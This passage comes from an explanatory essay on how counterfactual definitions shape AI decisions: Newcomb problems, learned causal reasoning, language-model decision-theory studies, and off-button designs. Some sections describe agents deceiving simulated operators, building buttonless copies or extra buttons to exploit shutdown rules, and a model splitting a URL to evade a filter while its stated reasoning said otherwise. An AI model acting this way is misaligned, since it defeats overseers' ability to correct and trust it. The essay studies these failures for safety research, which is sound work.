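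Pona and colleagues first translate the action into a category that matters to the user, in this case courage. They infer what they can about the chance factors behind the agent's courage from its choice to hide, then work out how courageous it would have been with the lion. Finally, they find actions that match that level of courage. This method makes the cautious options more likely.

Averaged over the chance factors, the method reproduces the agent's ordinary behavior in the new scene, so averages can't show that it is wrong. The same is true of the token-level method. The right choice between them depends on the user's question. For example, someone investigating whether the agent favors the second option on any menu would want the token-level answer.

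Someone still has to choose the categories. Pona and colleagues warn that too few will hide important differences and too many will make the result hard to interpret. An expert can define them, or a second language model can discover them. If a model discovers them and the answer feeds into an agent's score, that score will depend on how the model tends to draw categories.

Critics object that this is circular, because deciding which model serves a purpose best requires asking what would happen if people used each one, which is another counterfactual. Decision theory writer Chris Leong accepts the circularity and argues that circular justification may be better than eventually having no justification. In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Leong separates raw reality from reality with counterfactuals added, and suggests that an agent can model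 itself as having choices without believing that it has them, just as someone can round every number in a calculation without believing that the true values are whole numbers.

The pseudonymous writer tailcalled tried to reduce the circularity in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, a January 2022 reply to Leong. On this view, causality is real, while counterfactuals are edited versions of a causal system that people make up because they are convenient to query. Evolution could produce creatures that use counterfactuals without relying on counterfactuals itself, because many slightly different organisms actually existed and those that reasoned causally left more descendants.

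Tailcalled also sketches a proof that an AI does best if it follows causal decision theory. The proof assumes that the AI affects the world only through its output, has unlimited computing power, and was selected for the consequences of deploying it. Tailcalled concedes that none of these assumptions is realistic and that some circularity may return. A commenter objects that judging one decision theory better than another already requires a decision theory.

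Even if the evolutionary argument works, it doesn't show which of the three coin models is right. Under all three, an organism that faces each choice alone succeeds half the time with either action. Selection acts on what organisms do and what happens to them, so it can favor good predictions about actions without favoring any view of what the other action would have done on the same occasion.

The circle is harmless when people can check the purpose by experiment. If a hospital wants more patients to recover, it can use one model in half of its wards and another in the rest, and count recoveries. But if it wants no patient to end up worse off than they would have been, it would have to count exactly the cases on which the models disagree. The designers then have to choose a model as part of stating the goal, before the agent starts work. An agent that could settle the question later would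 have a reason to consult whichever doctor believes in the shared coin, just as the child chose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

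## Which counterfactual do trained systems use?

A designer who has chosen a definition still has to make the agent use it. Holtman's designs put the definition directly into the planning code, but most modern AI systems learn through training, which strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If two readings of a counterfactual earn the same score in every training episode, training does not favor the one the designer wrote down.

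Suppose a random number generator decides when the off button is pressed during training. Each plan then gets the same score whether the agent conditions on "no press" or intervenes to prevent a press, so an agent could learn either reading and pass every test. After deployment, operators press the button for reasons, and the agent's choice of plan can depend on which reading it learned.

### What trial and error teaches in Newcomb's problem

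Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of what training teaches an agent about the actions it doesn't take. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes both boxes if it intervenes on its choice and only the opaque box if it conditions on that choice.

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, worked out what an agent learns by playing such games over and over. Their agent keeps an estimate of the average reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The predictor can't foresee individual choices, but it knows p, the agent's probability of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. With 10 in a full opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, the average rewards are:

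- 10p for taking one box
- 10p + 5 for taking both boxes
- 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But an agent that takes one box 90% of the time finds that taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Both averages fall, but taking both still earns 5 more than taking one, so the agent keeps shifting until it always takes both boxes and earns 5. This happens even if its estimates are accurate at every stage.

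Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one in which every action used is the best available to an agent with that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent known to do this would earn 15 by taking both just once. The proof assumes that the agent never stops exploring. An agent that stops can get stuck taking one box, which happens to be the better outcome in this case.

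In effect, the agent learns the causal counterfactual. It estimates what an untaken action would yield if the predictor's forecast stayed the same. This reading arises because the predictor responds to the policy as a whole, not because anyone programmed it into the agent. If the predictor could foresee each choice with 99% accuracy, including the exploratory ones, taking one box would yield 9.9 on average and taking both would yield 5.1, so the same learning rule would lead the agent to take one box.

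Bell and colleagues expect such effects in ordinary applications like self-driving cars. A company might compare careful and aggressive driving by having a car pick a style at random each day. Other drivers don't know the day's style, so they treat the car the same, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. Once every car of this type drives carefully and other drivers know it, they cut in front of these cars more often. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for one day, but the company needed to know the effect of a reputation for careful driving.

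In some problems the agent never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between Damascus and Aleppo and earns 10 for avoiding Death, who knows the traveler's policy and picks a city with the same probabilities. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and earns 5 on average. An agent that follows its current preference 99% of the time can't randomize evenly. Death is nearly always in the city the agent prefers, so the agent keeps switching and earns about 0.2 on average. Bell and colleagues also had agents play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied their probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The agents kept cycling through the three moves, although always playing the same move would have guaranteed a draw.

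### Training a language model against its own copies

These results cover simple learners that keep an estimate for each action. Developers often train language models by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforcing the ones that score above the group's average. Researchers tested how this training affects Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI.

The model played 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. In one version, two market vendors each choose whether to hold their price or cut it. Each gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, that vendor gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each answer's score was its average payoff against the other answers in its group of 16.

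Suppose 12 of the 16 answers hold the price. Each of these is paired with 11 others that hold and 4 that slash, for an average score of about 0.47. Each answer that slashes is paired with 12 that hold and 3 that slash, for an average score of 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training reinforces slashing and weakens holding. This continues until every answer slashes and scores 0, although all of them would have scored 1 by holding.

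After 70 training steps, the model's opinions had also changed, and it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none. The researchers presented this only as a demonstration that the effect is possible, and they think it very unlikely that developers train their products on games this direct.

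### What language models say they would do

Released models show the opposite trend. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its capability questions ask what a given theory recommends, and have correct answers. Its attitude questions ask what the model itself prefers when causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favor the evidential answers on the attitude questions.

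Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model, reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Both capability and agreement with evidential theory rose when a model spent more computing time on a question. A later comparison across developers found a correlation of about 0.8 between capability and a preference for non-causal answers, with 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

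Nobody has established the cause of the trend. One suggestion is that the models have learned from online writing that argues against causal decision theory. Anthropic also mentions an argument that reinforcement learning should favor causal decision theory, because such training selects actions that cause high reward. That argument fits the results from Bell and colleagues' learners and the Kimi experiment, but not the trend.

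The evidential label may also be misleading, because functional decision theory usually gives the same answers in this dataset. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional theory or a closely related theory would recommend. It concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed in 90 of them, and it always chose the shared answer. It concluded that they disagreed in the other 12, and it chose functional theory's answer in 10 of those.

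One of those disagreements involves a blackmail letter from a perfect predictor. The predictor sends the letter if either there is no scandal and the recipient will pay $100 million, or there is a scandal that will cost $150 million and the recipient won't pay. Paying is therefore evidence that there is no scandal, and evidential theory recommends it. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, so Mythos 5 refused to pay. In the same transcript, it recognized the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out the expected answer, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

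Functional theory doesn't explain every departure from the evidential answers. Emery Cooper, who co-wrote the dataset, examined 17 questions where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with evidential theory. In Cooper's judgment, evidential and functional theory give the same answer to 13 of them. Cooper set aside another 16 questions that don't cleanly measure what the model would do. For example, one asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her agent will learn to follow causal decision theory. A "no" counts as a causal answer, but a model that rejects causal theory could also think the assistant has no such duty.

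The wording of a question can also change the answer. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default wording, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Yet when other researchers asked Fable 5 directly which theory is correct, it named functional decision theory, which implies taking one box, in all 100 samples.

### What they choose in a game

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested choices directly. They had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with a prompt that scored how similar the other player was from 0% to 100%. They took 10 samples at each score.

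| Model | Behavior as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from some point between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated in up to 70% of samples at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Chose randomly throughout, cooperating slightly more at higher scores |

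The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, as causal decision theory does. Others took the score as the probability that both players would make the same choice, which leaves open what the other player does in the remaining cases. Most of these models assumed the other player would then defect, but in a few samples the model assumed the other player would do the opposite of what it did.

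That assumption can change the decision. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the dilemma between identical programs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. With a similarity score of s, cooperating is worth 2s. If a player that differs always defects, defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate when s is above 50%. If a player that differs does the opposite of what the model does, defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so the model should cooperate only when s is above 75%. Between 50% and 75%, the decision depends on which assumption the model makes, and the prompt doesn't specify one.

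Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. When models compared their own reasoning with another model's, they consistently rated the two as highly similar. An opponent that can supply or influence the score could therefore persuade a model that responds to it to cooperate, and then defect against that model.

These studies mostly measured either stated attitudes or choices, so it is hard to say how well the two match. The Kimi experiment measured both, and they moved in the same direction but by different amounts. Training the model to defect against its copies changed only about a third of the dataset answers that had favored evidential theory alone.

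There also seems to be no published test of a language model whose goal contains a counterfactual. The counterfactual oracle and the agent in the career gridworld had such goals, but their designers specified how to compute the counterfactual. The tests of language models show how a model supposes its own action, but not how it would suppose the state of a button. A model that takes one box could still interpret "nobody presses the button" either way.

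### One button or every copy?

When an agent has copies, the supposition about its action interacts with the supposition about the button. Developers run many instances of the same model and test it in simulations, so "the button" may refer to several buttons. Wentworth's idea of intervening on every simulated copy is one way to interpret "the button".

Suppose a factory's operators simulate each day's work the night before, including simulated operators and a simulated button. If somebody presses the simulated button, the real agent gets 2 units of material in the morning. Otherwise it gets 10. Honest behavior leads to a simulated press half the time. A deceptive plan uses up 1 unit but lowers the chance of a simulated press to 10%. The agent is scored on its real output under an intervention that keeps the real button from being pressed.

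| How the agent chooses | Only the real button is supposed unpressed | Both buttons are supposed unpressed |
|---|---|---|
| Causally | Honesty is better by 1 | Honesty 10, deception 9 |
| Functionally | Honesty 6, deception 8.2 | Honesty 10, deception 9 |

An agent that chooses causally treats last night's simulation as finished, so deception only wastes a unit. For an agent that chooses functionally, deception also changes the simulation, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2. Even a causal agent would deceive if it thought it was equally likely to be simulated or real. Deception would then raise tomorrow's real output by 3.2 if the agent is simulated and lower today's by 1 if it is real, for an average gain of 1.1.

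If the agent supposes that both buttons stay up, it loses this incentive, but its plans become unrealistic. It expects 10 units every morning, although an honest agent gets only 2 on half of those mornings. It would therefore sign a contract with a ruinous penalty for late delivery.

The wider supposition also helps when the agent builds copies of itself. Suppose a copy can do work worth 10, operators would press its button half the time before it starts, and building it without a button reduces that value by 1. If the supposition covers only the original button, a copy with a button is worth 5 and a copy without one is worth 9. If it covers both buttons, the values are 10 and 9, so the agent includes the button. In the design with two subagents, the one that wants a shutdown would object to a copy without a button in either case, but under the narrow supposition the other subagent would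 have a reason to bargain for such a copy.

A critic of that design worried that the subagents, each certain of the button's state, would make copies without the part that receives the button's signal. Wentworth replied that they are certain only about the button. Each expects the button to be in its favor and loses if a copy misreads it, so both want the connection to work. This reply assumes the designers intervene on the button itself. If they intervene on the signal that every copy receives, neither subagent has a reason to maintain the connection.

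However, the wider supposition creates a new exploit. The factory agent saved 1 unit by connecting a waste tank that empties when somebody presses the button. With a single button, inspectors can check what the agent has connected to it. If the supposition covers every instance, the agent can build 50 more buttons that count as instances, connect a tank to each, and save 50 units. The designers could restrict the supposition to buttons that existed before the launch, but then the agent would again gain by building copies without buttons.

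### Telling exploitation from misunderstanding

If a trained agent builds an arm that presses its button when a coin lands tails, it may be exploiting its goal or may have misunderstood it. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing the scoring rule while keeping the plain-language instruction the same.

Suppose heads is worth 10, tails is worth 0, and building the arm subtracts 1. Watching the coin is then worth 5 under either rule, while building the arm is worth 9 if the score conditions on "no press" and 4 if it uses intervention. Researchers would train some agents under each rule, using only episodes with random presses, where the rules agree. They would then tell each agent its exact rule and give it the chance to build the arm. In separate sessions, they would ask the agents what each plan scores and what the designers wanted, much as the 2024 dataset separates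 capability from attitude.

| Builds the arm under conditioning | Builds the arm under intervention | Knows what the designers wanted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | It knowingly exploits the definition |
| Yes | No | No | It follows the score without understanding the purpose |
| Yes | Yes | No | It misunderstands the goal |
| No | No | Yes | It does what the designers meant |

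Changing the arm's cost would be another check. At a cost of 6, the arm is worth only 4 even under conditioning, so an agent that follows the score should stop building it, but an agent that thinks the designers asked for an arm might keep building it.

The researchers would need a new story to replace the coin and the arm, because a model may have read about that example. They would also have to allow for a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, which its visible reasoning may not reveal. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 split a web address into fragments to get past a filter, but wrote in its reasoning that it was checking whether the network was reachable. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text described the step as a trick to bypass the filter. Anthropic warns that this tool can produce false descriptions, so researchers could use it to support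 the comparison between scoring rules but not to replace it.
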